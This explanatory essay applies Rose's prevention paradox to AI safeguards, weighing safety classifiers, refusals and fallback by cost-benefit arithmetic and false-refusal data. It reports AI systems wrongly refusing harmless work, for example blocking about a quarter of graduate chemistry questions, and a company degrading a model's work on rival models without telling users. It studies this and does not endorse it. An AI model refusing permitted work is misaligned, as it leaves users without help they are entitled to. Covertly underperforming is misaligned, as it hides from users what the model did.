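# Why AI safeguards applied to everyone feel costly to users who rarely benefit

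## The prevention paradox and the AI safeguards it applies to

The prevention paradox is that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each person in it. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described it in 1981, in a *British Medical Journal* paper on heart disease, and made it part of a general theory of prevention in a 1985 paper in the *International Journal of Epidemiology*. His examples included immunisation and seat belts. Most people who wear a seat belt all their lives would have been unharmed without one, but a country where everyone wears them has far fewer road deaths.

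AI systems now have similar measures. A company worried that a few people will use its chatbot to plan a cyberattack or make a pathogen applies a filter to all its users. A nursing student whose harmless question triggers the filter sees no benefit from it. Here, *safeguard* means any filter, trained refusal or access rule meant to stop an AI system from contributing to harm. How well Rose's reasoning fits such safeguards depends on its details, which are less familiar than the name "prevention paradox".

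### Two questions about disease

Rose encouraged his medical students to ask why this patient got this disease at this time. He thought the question was an excellent starting point, but that they shouldn't stop there. To answer it, researchers compare sick people with the healthy people around them, and that comparison can't reveal a cause that everyone shares. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, such studies would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only susceptibility would differ between those who got it and those who did not.

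Rose therefore separated the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate. Blood pressure varies about as much, proportionately, among middle-aged men in the London civil service as among Kenyan nomads, but the whole London distribution is higher. Rose thought the variation among the civil servants was mainly genetic. A researcher could explain all of that variation and still not know why hypertension is common in London and absent among the nomads.

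Each question has its own prevention strategy. The *high-risk strategy* is to find the people at greatest risk and act on them alone, as when a doctor screens for high cholesterol and gives dietary advice to the patients with the highest readings. The *population strategy* applies to everyone, whatever their individual risk, and aims to shift the whole distribution of risk, as with a law that cuts the salt in processed food.

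Rose saw several advantages in the high-risk strategy. The advice suits the person who gets it, so the patient has a reason to follow it and the doctor has a reason to give it. Scarce staff time goes to the people who need it most. And if a treatment's side effects are about the same for everybody, the people who benefit most also have the best balance of benefit over harm. In one trial, Rose's team screened about 20,000 London civil servants, picked out about 1,500 smokers with other danger signs, and counselled a random half of them to stop smoking. Rose called the results excellent and attributed them to the men knowing they had a special reason to quit.

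His objections were partly practical. Doctors have to repeat the screening, the people who turn up are often those who need it least, and it finds many borderline cases that have no suitable treatment. The approach is also palliative, because it protects susceptible people but leaves the cause in place, so every generation has to start again. People have to eat or drink differently from their friends, which few manage for long. Above all, doctors are bad at predicting which individuals will fall ill. In the UK Heart Disease Prevention Project, the 2% of men at greatest risk had both the standard risk factors and early signs of poor blood supply to the heart. Over five years, 22% of them had a heart attack, against 4% of all the men. But nearly four in five of the high-risk men had no heart attack, and the group accounted for only 12% of the attacks.

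The population strategy has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Rose called it radical because it targets the cause of disease. Its potential benefit is also large. He calculated from the Framingham Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. The strategy can also change social norms, and once not smoking is normal, people don't need persuading not to smoke. But each participant gains little and so has little motive to take part. Doctors get discouraged too, because an anti-smoking campaign that succeeds with 5 or 10% of patients feels like failure, and patients don't thank them for heart attacks that never happened. Finally, Rose worried that a tiny harm can cancel a tiny benefit, as seems to have happened with the cholesterol drug clofibrate.

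That worry led Rose to distinguish between two kinds of population measure. He was willing to presume a measure safe if it removed something abnormal, such as cigarette smoke or polluted air. If it left the underlying cause in place and inserted something new between the cause and the person, such as a drug or a vaccine, he put the burden of proof on its advocates. A chatbot filter belongs in the second group because it is an addition that removes neither the dangerous capability nor the people who would misuse it.

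Rose did not think the two strategies usually competed. He regarded the high-risk strategy as a temporary measure, needed as long as the causes of a population's disease rate were unknown or could not be controlled. Later researchers have challenged parts of this ranking.

### The arithmetic of many small risks

The 1985 paper makes its central point with figures on Down's syndrome and the mother's age. The last column below shows how many cases each age group would contribute to 100,000 births, calculated by multiplying Rose's risks by his shares of births.

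| Mother's age | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of all births | Share of all cases | Cases in 100,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78% | 51% | 55 |
| 30–34 | 1.3 | 16% | 20% | 21 |
| 35–39 | 3.7 | 5% | 16% | 19 |
| 40–44 | 13.1 | 0.95% | 11% | 12 |
| 45 and over | 34.6 | 0.05% | 2% | 2 |

A mother of 45 or over runs about fifty times the risk of a mother under 30. But there are only 50 such mothers in 100,000, and 78,000 under 30. Mothers under 30 have the lowest risk of anyone in the table and account for 51% of the cases; mothers of 40 and over account for 13%. A programme confined to the older group would miss 87% of what it was looking for. (Rose's table also prints an overall rate of 1.5 per 1,000, which does not fit the rows above it. They imply about 1.1. The shares are unaffected.)

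The same numbers also show what taking part in a programme for everyone would be like. There is about one case in 70 births among mothers of 40 and over, but only about one in 1,430 among mothers under 30. If all the younger mothers were tested, about 1,429 of every 1,430 would learn only that nothing was wrong.

### Three ideas with one name

Public health writers have used "prevention paradox" for both halves of this example, and the phrase gained another meaning during the COVID-19 pandemic.

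Some writers use "prevention paradox" to mean that most cases can come from people at low or moderate risk. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, a 2022 paper, defines it this way and gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for more of the total burden of disease than heavy drinkers do because there are so many of them. The World Health Organization's *World Health Report* of 2002, reproduced by the teaching site NextGenU, counts the same idea among the "most fundamental axioms in preventive medicine". "Axiom" is a little strong, since the pattern holds only for some distributions of risk. If the risk to mothers of 40 and over were ten times what Rose's table gives, they would account for about 60% of cases, and a programme aimed at them alone would look much better.

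Rose himself reserved the name "prevention paradox" for a different point, that a measure which greatly benefits the population "offers little to each participating individual". *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (J. Paul Kelleher, 2013) gives a simplified example. Suppose each of 300 million people has a 2-in-10-million chance of dying from some disease, and a measure halves that chance. The measure prevents 30 deaths but lowers each person's risk by only 1 in 10 million, about the risk the average American accepts on the average car trip. Peter Franzkowiak's *Präventionsparadox*, an entry in a glossary from Germany's federal public health institute, adds that, conversely, a measure that greatly helps a small high-risk group may do little or nothing for the population as a whole.

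This weakens support for preventive measures. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026) point out in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* that people may see little reward in changing their habits when doing so averts only a few cases of illness, and that the public may not back a measure that requires such changes. Even people who know the theory can react this way. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John recalls a prominent epidemiologist who had just given a talk in praise of Rose's population strategies, then complained angrily that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway. He asked why the police bothered with people like his friend when they could go after boy-racers. John thinks the complaint reflects a real conflict between protecting those in most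 danger and doing the most good overall, both of which people have reason to care about.

This second meaning matters most for AI safeguards, and "prevention paradox" refers to it from here on. It does not depend on the first. In Rose's examples, most cases come from the low-risk majority, which is why he wanted to reach that group. But the danger from the worst kinds of AI misuse may come almost entirely from a few malicious people, and a company filters everyone's requests because it cannot reliably tell in advance who those people are.

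In its third meaning, the prevention paradox is that effective precautions look unnecessary afterwards because they kept the damage small. A better name for this is the *preparedness paradox*. The virologist Christian Drosten, the German government's leading adviser on the new coronavirus, called it the prevention paradox in an April 2020 interview with the journalist Laura Spinney (*Christian Drosten*, 2020; also carried by the health news site CodeBlue). He said Germans could see that their hospitals were coping and so did not understand why their shops had to shut. Franzkowiak describes a slower version with vaccines. As a disease disappears, people lose sight of it, and the vaccine's rare side effects come to look worse than the illness.

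*Das Präventionsparadox-Paradox* (2021), a notice from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, summarises an opinion piece in which the philosopher Markus Gabriel dismissed Drosten's argument as "pseudo-scientific nonsense" used to defend severe restrictions on basic rights. The dismissal is too sweeping, but there is a fair point behind it. Someone who reads every absence of disaster as proof of successful prevention can never be shown to be wrong. The claim that prevention worked needs a comparison with somewhere that took fewer precautions, or took them later. Drosten offered one when he told Germans to look at New York and Spain.

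### Safeguards on AI systems in 2026

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class. Together, the two releases illustrate most of the safeguards now in use.

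*Trained refusal* is part of the model itself. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. The safeguard applies to everyone who uses the model.

*Safety classifiers* are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the main model, that check requests and answers and flag those they classify as dangerous. This is hard because much advanced work is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic gives the example that being able to predict how a genetic change affects the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Classifiers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company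 made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wider margin causes more *false refusals*, which are harmless requests that the system declines, blocks or sends to a weaker model.

From the user's side, a classifier is a population strategy in Rose's sense, because it covers everyone regardless of how dangerous they are, and its developers know that this includes harmless people. It resembles his high-risk strategy in that it screens everything and acts only on what it flags. Unlike Rose's doctors, though, it sorts requests rather than people, so a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner who type the same sentence will ordinarily get the same treatment.

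Instead of refusing a flagged request, an AI system can pass it to a less capable model to answer, which is called *fallback*. At launch, Fable 5 handed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user so. It did the same with suspected *distillation*, the large-scale harvesting of a model's answers to train a rival. Fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, although most requests in biology and chemistry triggered it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that later changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for the next version. These figures cover only the times a safeguard steps in, but the classifiers also check the other 95% of sessions, where users have no reason to notice them.

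*Usage rules* are the written terms that every customer accepts. They restrict only people who want to do what they forbid, and on their own they do little to stop anyone willing to break them, so companies back them with other measures. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models. At the launch of Fable 5, the company said it would enforce this ban by making the model less effective at such work without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduced the company's statement on his blog, believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. The company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

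Another way to enforce rules is to look for patterns of misuse after the event. This is closer to the high-risk strategy because it can pick out particular accounts by their behavior, but it still starts with everyone's traffic. To allow this analysis, Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. With Fable 5.1, it let eligible customers choose no retention while it prepared a system that stores the data under the customer's own control.

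*Age and identity checks* ask users to show their age or identity before they can use some or all of a service. The resulting restriction may apply only to a few users, such as children, but everyone has to go through the check. A company without such a check may have to treat all its users alike. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access to it returned the next day.

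*Vetted access* means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose a company has checked. Mythos 5 is the clearest example, and Anthropic planned a similar programme for a small number of life scientists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on. Axios reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also reserves unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking abilities for vetted researchers and partners. Of all these safeguards, vetted access depends most on knowing who the individual user is. Rose's doctors looked for the people in most danger so they could treat them, but companies use vetting to find the people who pose the least danger and exempt them, leaving everyone who has not applied behind the filters.

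## How small costs and rare catastrophes add up

Judging whether a safeguard on a widely used AI system is worthwhile requires adding up the small burden it places on each user and comparing the total with the value of a slightly lower chance of catastrophe.

### Totals and personal shares

Let *N* be the number of users, and *c* the average cost of the safeguard to one user over a year. The cost includes time lost to false refusals, work that people give up on, slower answers and any rise in price. Then:

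total cost per year = *N* × *c*

Let Δ*p* ("delta *p*") be the amount by which the safeguard lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and *L* the number of people the catastrophe would kill. On average, the safeguard averts this many deaths a year:

expected deaths averted = Δ*p* × *L*

If the catastrophe is equally likely to kill anyone in a population of *P* people, each person's share of the benefit is the total divided by *P*:

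fall in each person's yearly risk = Δ*p* × *L* ÷ *P*

Take a hypothetical event that would kill 1 million of the world's 8 billion people, and a safeguard that cuts its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points, say from 0.3% to 0.2%. Here Δ*p* is 0.001, so the safeguard averts 1,000 expected deaths a year. But each person's risk falls by only 1 in 8 million, about the same as the car-trip risk in Kelleher's example. (Some philosophers object to adding up tiny benefits in this way at all.)

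The safeguard saves an expected 1,000 people a year because, on average, it saves a million people in one year out of 1,000 and makes no difference in the other 999. Over 20 years, it has a 98% chance of saving no one. Seat belts, by contrast, save some people every year, and statisticians can count the fall in deaths.

Doctors' standard measure of a benefit like this is the *number needed to treat*, which is how many people must receive an intervention for one of them to be spared the harm. It equals one divided by the fall in each person's risk. Vineis (2025), in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*, reports that 217 people have to take statins to prevent one non-fatal heart attack. For cancer screening, the figures over a programme's first eight years were 781 women for each breast cancer death prevented and 1,250 people for each colorectal cancer death prevented.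 Vineis thinks the measure captures Rose's paradox well, because it depends on how common the harm is as well as on how well the treatment works. When the harm is rare, even an excellent treatment has a large number needed to treat.

In the hypothetical case, the safeguard must apply to 8 million people for one year, or 1 million people for eight years, to avert one death. That is roughly a thousand times the figures for cancer screening. The safeguard may still be a good idea, since a filter that most people never notice burdens each of them far less than a mammogram does. The total burden of averting one death depends on both the number of people covered and the burden on each.

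Comparing the two totals requires putting a dollar value on a life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones, uses the roughly $10 million that American policymakers apply. At that value, averting 1,000 expected deaths a year is worth $10 billion a year. If 1 billion people use the AI systems, the safeguard is worth having as long as it costs the average user less than $10 a year. A user whose time is worth $20 an hour would reach that limit after spending half an hour a year rephrasing blocked questions. A lower value per life would reduce the limit in proportion.

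The safeguards inconvenience users, but they mostly protect people who don't use the systems. If users run the same risk as everyone else, only 125 of the 1,000 expected deaths averted are among the 1 billion users, and the other 875 are among non-users.

### Rare requests and false alarms

So far Δ*p* and *c* have been assumptions. For a safety classifier, Δ*p* depends on how many dangerous requests it stops, and much of *c* comes from the harmless requests it stops. The balance between Δ*p* and *c* depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of requests that are dangerous.

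Suppose that 10 requests in a million are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. For every million requests, it will catch 9 or 10 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 500 harmless ones. About 98% of the requests it flags are therefore harmless, even though it classifies 99.95% of all requests correctly.

The next table shows what the same filter would do with different traffic.

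| Dangerous requests per million | Caught | False alarms | False alarms per dangerous request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 500 | 526 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 53 |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 0.5 |

This is why test results can be misleading. If half the test requests were dangerous, the filter would catch 1,900 of them for every false alarm.

A filter that caught every dangerous request would stop only one more for every two million requests, and the 500 false alarms per million would remain. The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate about fiftyfold, to 0.001%, to get down to one false alarm per dangerous request caught. This is difficult because a classifier typically flags requests that score above a threshold, and raising the threshold increases the risk of missing dangerous ones.

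Some users can also face a much higher rate than the overall 0.05%. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on five openly available models. Schwarz trained each probe on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests and set its threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. The probes separated the two kinds almost perfectly. Schwarz then tested them, unchanged, on 70 matched pairs, each with one request for harmful help and one about legitimate work on the same topic. The probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones. The harmful request in a pair usually got the higher score, but scores varied so much from pair to pair that no single threshold worked well.

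The overall rate of false alarms can be low even if the filter often blocks people doing legitimate work on dangerous topics. Suppose that 600 of the million requests are such work and the filter blocks 80% of them. Those blocks account for 480 of the 500 false alarms, leaving 20 for everyone else. A vaccine researcher's request then has a four-in-five chance of being blocked, while an ordinary user's request has about a 1 in 50,000 chance.

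Schwarz's percentages come from research probes, so they aren't the error rates of any company's filter. The problem may also be partly fixable, since probes he trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction on all three models he tried.

### How much worse a harmful answer must be

Fifty-three false alarms for each dangerous request sounds like a poor bargain, but that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let π be the base rate, *s* the share of dangerous requests that the filter stops, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags. For each request that arrives, the filter prevents π × *s* harmful answers on average and causes (1 − π) × *f* false refusals. If one harmful answer is *k* times as bad as one false refusal, the filter does more good than harm when:

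*k* × π × *s* > (1 − π) × *f*

Dividing both sides by π × *s* gives the break-even ratio, *k*\*:

*k*\* = ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (*f* ÷ *s*)

With 10 dangerous requests in a million, the first term is 99,999. The second is 0.0005 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.00053. Multiplying them gives about 53, the number of false alarms per dangerous request caught. So the filter is worthwhile if one harmful answer is more than 53 times as bad as one false refusal.

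That is a low bar if the harmful answer helps somebody make a weapon, but most answers to dangerous requests would not. The person asking may be idly curious, fail anyway, or find the same information elsewhere. A fair comparison therefore multiplies the size of the harm by the chance that the answer causes it.

Suppose a false refusal costs the user $5. The filter then breaks even if answering a dangerous request does $263 of expected harm. If the danger is a $10,000 fraud, at least 1 in 38 such answers would have to lead to one to justify the filter. If it is a single death, valued at $10 million, 1 in 38,000 would be enough. For an event that kills a million people, the figure is 1 in 38 billion. A filter with the same error rates could therefore be unjustified against petty fraud but well worth using against pandemics, so it makes sense for a company to tolerate many more false refusals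 on some subjects than on others.

The formula leaves out costs that fall on every request, flagged or not. If checking a request costs a tenth of a cent in computing and delay, a million requests add $1,000 to the $2,500 cost of false refusals. The break-even harm then rises from $263 to $368.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, give the same formula in a study of an accidental safeguard. They found that attaching a blank white image to a written request made several AI models more likely to refuse it, although the image had nothing to do with the request. They measured the effect on harmless requests that sounded sensitive and on a matching set of harmful ones, with 100 requests in each. Three of the four commercial models they tested showed a clear rise in false refusals:

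| Model | Rise in false refusals (percentage points) | Fall in harmful answers (percentage points) | Rise ÷ fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 18 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23 | 6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 5 | 6.8 |

The last column corresponds to *f* ÷ *s*, and it would equal the break-even ratio if harmful and harmless requests were equally common. Zhang and colleagues warn that real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless, which makes the trade-off much worse. If 1 in 100 sensitive-sounding requests were harmful, a harmful answer would have to be between 280 and 673 times as bad as a false refusal for the safeguard to break even. The 673 figure is uncertain because it rests on GPT-4o mini giving five fewer harmful answers out of 100, which could be chance.

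They also found that false refusals can rise even when a model already gives few harmful answers. Without the blank image, Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model, gave harmful answers to only 2% of harmful requests. Adding the image still raised its false refusals by 29 points.

The same thing can happen when a company deliberately adds one safeguard on top of another. Suppose trained refusal already stops 9 of the 10 dangerous requests in a million. A filter that catches 95% of what remains now prevents about one harmful answer instead of 9 or 10. If it still raises 500 false alarms, the break-even ratio rises from 53 to 526. But a person who can get past a model's trained refusals is probably more skilled than most, and the one remaining request may be more dangerous than the other nine combined.

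### When a small harm cancels a small benefit

These calculations treat a false refusal as an inconvenience with an assigned value. But a safeguard might also injure people, in which case Rose's warning about tiny harms and tiny benefits would apply.

In the World Health Organization's trial of clofibrate, the drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though its fatal complications affected only about 1 person in 1,000 each year.

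Suppose a drug cuts deaths from heart disease by a fifth but kills 1 in 1,000 of the people who take it each year. For a man with a 1% yearly risk of dying from heart disease, the drug prevents 2 deaths in 1,000 and causes 1, so he should take it. For a man with a 0.2% risk, it prevents only 0.4 deaths in 1,000, so he should not. The benefit and harm are equal at a risk of 0.5%. If most people are below that level, giving the drug to everyone could cause more deaths than it prevents, even though giving it to high-risk patients saves lives.

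Rose added that risks this small may be hard or impossible to detect. A five-year trial might compare 5,000 people on a drug with 5,000 not taking it. If 5 in 1,000 of the untreated people die each year, and the drug kills 1 more in 1,000 each year, researchers should expect about 150 deaths in the treated group and 125 in the other. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the trial would probably not show whether the drug was responsible. Yet if 10 million people took the drug, it would kill 10,000 of them a year.

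The hypothetical AI safeguard has the same weakness. It averts 1,000 expected deaths a year, so it would save no lives overall if it led to the death of one in a million of its 1 billion users each year. A filter might block an urgent question about an overdose or delay an engineer repairing a hospital's computers. Whether any real safeguard does that much harm is an open question, and one death in a million would be far harder to detect than clofibrate's one in a thousand. Fallback should reduce the danger, since the user still gets an answer. But if the burden of proof lies with a measure's advocates, as Rose argued, AI companies should look for injuries of this kind as well as count annoyed users.

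### Working with an unknown probability

Δ*p*, the difference between the probability of disaster with the safeguard and without it, is the least certain number here because both probabilities are unknown. Safety researchers can count crashes with and without seat belts, but no AI system has yet caused a disaster that killed a million people, so there is no frequency to count. New models also replace old ones within months, so a year without a disaster from one generation is weak evidence about the next.

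Insurers have faced this problem before. In a 2026 paper for the American research organisation RAND, Brian Jackson recalls fears after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that private insurers would stop covering terrorism because they were so unsure of the form and size of future attacks, and he sees similar uncertainties with AI. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could give a reasonable estimate of the losses from a specified event, but it would still be much harder to estimate how likely the event is.

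*Break-even analysis* gets round part of the difficulty by asking how large the unknown number would have to be. If *V* is the value placed on averting one death, the smallest reduction in yearly probability that justifies a safeguard is:

Δ*p*\* = (*N* × *c*) ÷ (*L* × *V*)

Jackson and David Frelinger take this kind of approach in an October 2025 RAND report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, which explores what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. The events in its subtitle range from industrial accidents through "9/11s" to extinction. The table below applies the formula to events of roughly those sizes, for a safeguard that costs $10 billion a year, with each death valued at $10 million. The death tolls are illustrative.

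| Event | Deaths | Value of averting it | Reduction in yearly probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial accident | 100 | $1 billion | Impossible for one event; it would have to prevent ten a year |
| Attack on the scale of 9/11 | 3,000 | $30 billion | 33 percentage points |
| The hypothetical catastrophe | 1 million | $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| Human extinction | 8 billion | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 8 million |

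People with very different estimates of the danger can use this table. Someone who is sure that AI will never cause anything worse than an industrial accident should reject the safeguard unless such accidents would be frequent. If someone thinks there is a real chance of extinction, they should accept the safeguard even if they believe it would reduce that chance by only a tiny amount. For events that would kill thousands or millions, the decision depends heavily on the actual probability, so better evidence about it could change the decision.

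Jones's calculation deals with an extreme case. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States' annual output per head. If the danger lies in the next two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of national income every year, depending on how well the spending works. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1% of national income a year was justified even when he placed no value on future generations. He told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school's magazine, that nobody quite knows the risk, but that even a 1% probability would justify economically large measures.

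Carl Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about government policy on nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies spending much more on prevention, even without *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They think one well-known longtermist argument is unsuitable for a democratic government because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

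If the risk is as high as 1%, removing all of it would give each person a 1-in-100 chance of being saved, which is better than the 1 in 217 from statins. But no single filter removes the whole risk. If one filter removes a hundredth of it, spread over 20 years, each person's chance of being saved by that filter is 1 in 200,000 per year, and the prevention paradox applies again. A full set of safeguards could therefore be well worth having for every individual, even though each safeguard, judged alone, gives that individual almost no benefit.

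Break-even analysis is least useful for the largest disasters. If lowering the yearly probability of extinction by 1 in 8 million is enough to justify a cost of $10 billion, no experiment could show whether a safeguard achieves that reduction. An experiment also couldn't rule out that the safeguard raises the probability by the same amount, perhaps by driving users to a less careful company's model or by slowing down people who work on defences. And if almost any safeguard passes, the test cannot help a company choose between them. To choose, the company needs to know how much danger each safeguard removes relative to the burden it puts on users, and it can at least measure the burden.

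## What safeguards cost users and who pays most

Safety classifiers affect users in two main ways. They take computing power to run, and a company can pass that expense on to all its customers through prices or usage limits. They also cause false refusals, mostly for people whose work or studies take them close to a dangerous subject. Averages over all users reflect the shared expense fairly well but understate how much false refusals affect these people.

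### What live traffic shows

Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described two classifiers that guarded the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model against requests about chemical weapons. One checked each request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. Both were smaller than the main model, but together they processed all of its input and output, which increased the computing required by 23.7%.

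The researchers measured refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because that count is small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

An earlier prototype, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Its designers had put resistance to attack ahead of convenience. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74% and resisted attack better in automated tests, although human testers had not tried to break it. The improvements included more training data and a much longer written list of harmless topics. So some false refusals result from protecting against attack, but others happen because the developer hasn't finished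 the filter.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a far cheaper design. Its first stage is a probe of the kind Schwarz tested, which costs almost nothing because it reuses computation that the main model has already done. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system ended up flagging 0.05% of traffic, or 1 request in 2,000. The researchers compared it with three earlier designs:

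| Design | Added computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

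The newest design adds less than 1% to the computing needed, if the previous generation added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured.

The fall in refusals is less impressive than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their table lists the previous generation at 0.073%, and two of the designs in between refused less than the final one. The 0.05% and 0.38% also aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of requests and the second a share of conversations, which can each contain many requests.

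Developers also partly choose the flag rate. For the earlier designs, the researchers set the classifiers' thresholds to refuse about 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how much protection they could get at that rate.

The 0.05% comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which a new system processes live traffic and records what it would have done. This one covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The method gives a realistic mix of requests without inconveniencing anyone. But because the filter blocked nobody, users had no reason to rephrase a blocked question and trigger the filter again, or to give up and take their work elsewhere. The rate in actual use could therefore be higher or lower.

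The 0.05% flag rate counts every request the system flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it is an upper limit on the share of traffic that this filter wrongly stops. Someone would have to read the requests to tell which flags are mistakes. Nearly all of the 500 flags per million are mistakes if 10 requests in a million are dangerous, as in the earlier example, but more than half are correct if 300 in a million are dangerous and the filter catches 95% of them. The flag rate also leaves out false refusals by the main model, which can be just as common. On a set of 1,000 real chemistry questions, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 3.6% and their classifiers blocked a further 3.4%.

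### What borderline questions show

Testers can also measure false refusals by using prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, so every refusal is a mistake. Refusal rates on these tests can be very high.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an openly available model from 2023. Four had adjustable thresholds, and the researchers set each of those to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. When they tried harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the seven safeguards together refused 83%.

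The combined safeguards were also worse than separate tests suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each safeguard alone and combined the results, which gave an estimate of only 60%. One possible reason is that the safeguards run in sequence, so one that alters a prompt changes what the next one receives. A company that tests each safeguard separately could underestimate their combined effect on users.

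The 83% result shows that a filter's error rate on ordinary requests is a poor predictor of its error rate on borderline ones. Schwarz's probes had the same weakness. The figure is not an estimate for any commercial chatbot, because Vicuna-7B is old and weak, the researchers chose the safeguards for an experiment, and three of the seven had no threshold to set at 1%.

Figures of 0.05% and 83% can both be accurate because they measure different things. A live-traffic rate measures how much of a company's service a filter disrupts, but it is almost useless for judging how the filter treats a rare kind of request, such as the vaccine researcher's in the earlier example. A borderline test measures how well the filter distinguishes legitimate requests from similar-looking dangerous ones, and developers can use it to compare two filters. It doesn't measure how many people make such requests, and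 its score depends largely on the choice of prompts.

Developers can use both kinds of test to set a threshold. Sharma and colleagues decided in advance that their classifiers could add up to 0.5 percentage points of refusals on longer real conversations, but up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a public collection of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse.

Their results also show how steeply the rate climbs within a single subject. The same classifiers, with the same settings, gave these results:

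| What the researchers tested | Extra requests blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of school and university exam questions | 1.50% |
| Real chatbot conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions | 26.05% |

An ordinary user had less than a 1 in 250 chance of being blocked in a given conversation, compared with about 1 in 4 for someone asking graduate-level chemistry questions. None of these questions was about making weapons. The classifiers seem to have handled advanced chemistry too poorly to distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones, and the researchers found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection. Better classifiers should therefore help specialists, though they would use more computing power for everyone's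 conversations.

### The same average, shared differently

If 0.05% of requests are flagged, someone who makes 5,000 requests a year would expect 2.5 flags. If flags were random, they would be a small nuisance shared by nearly everyone. About 8% of such users would get none in a year, and fewer than 1 in 200 would get more than seven.

If all the flags instead fell on 2% of users, each of them would get 125 a year, or one every other working day, and the other 98% would get none. The average would still be 2.5, but it would no longer describe any user's experience, and a survey of typical users would show no problem.

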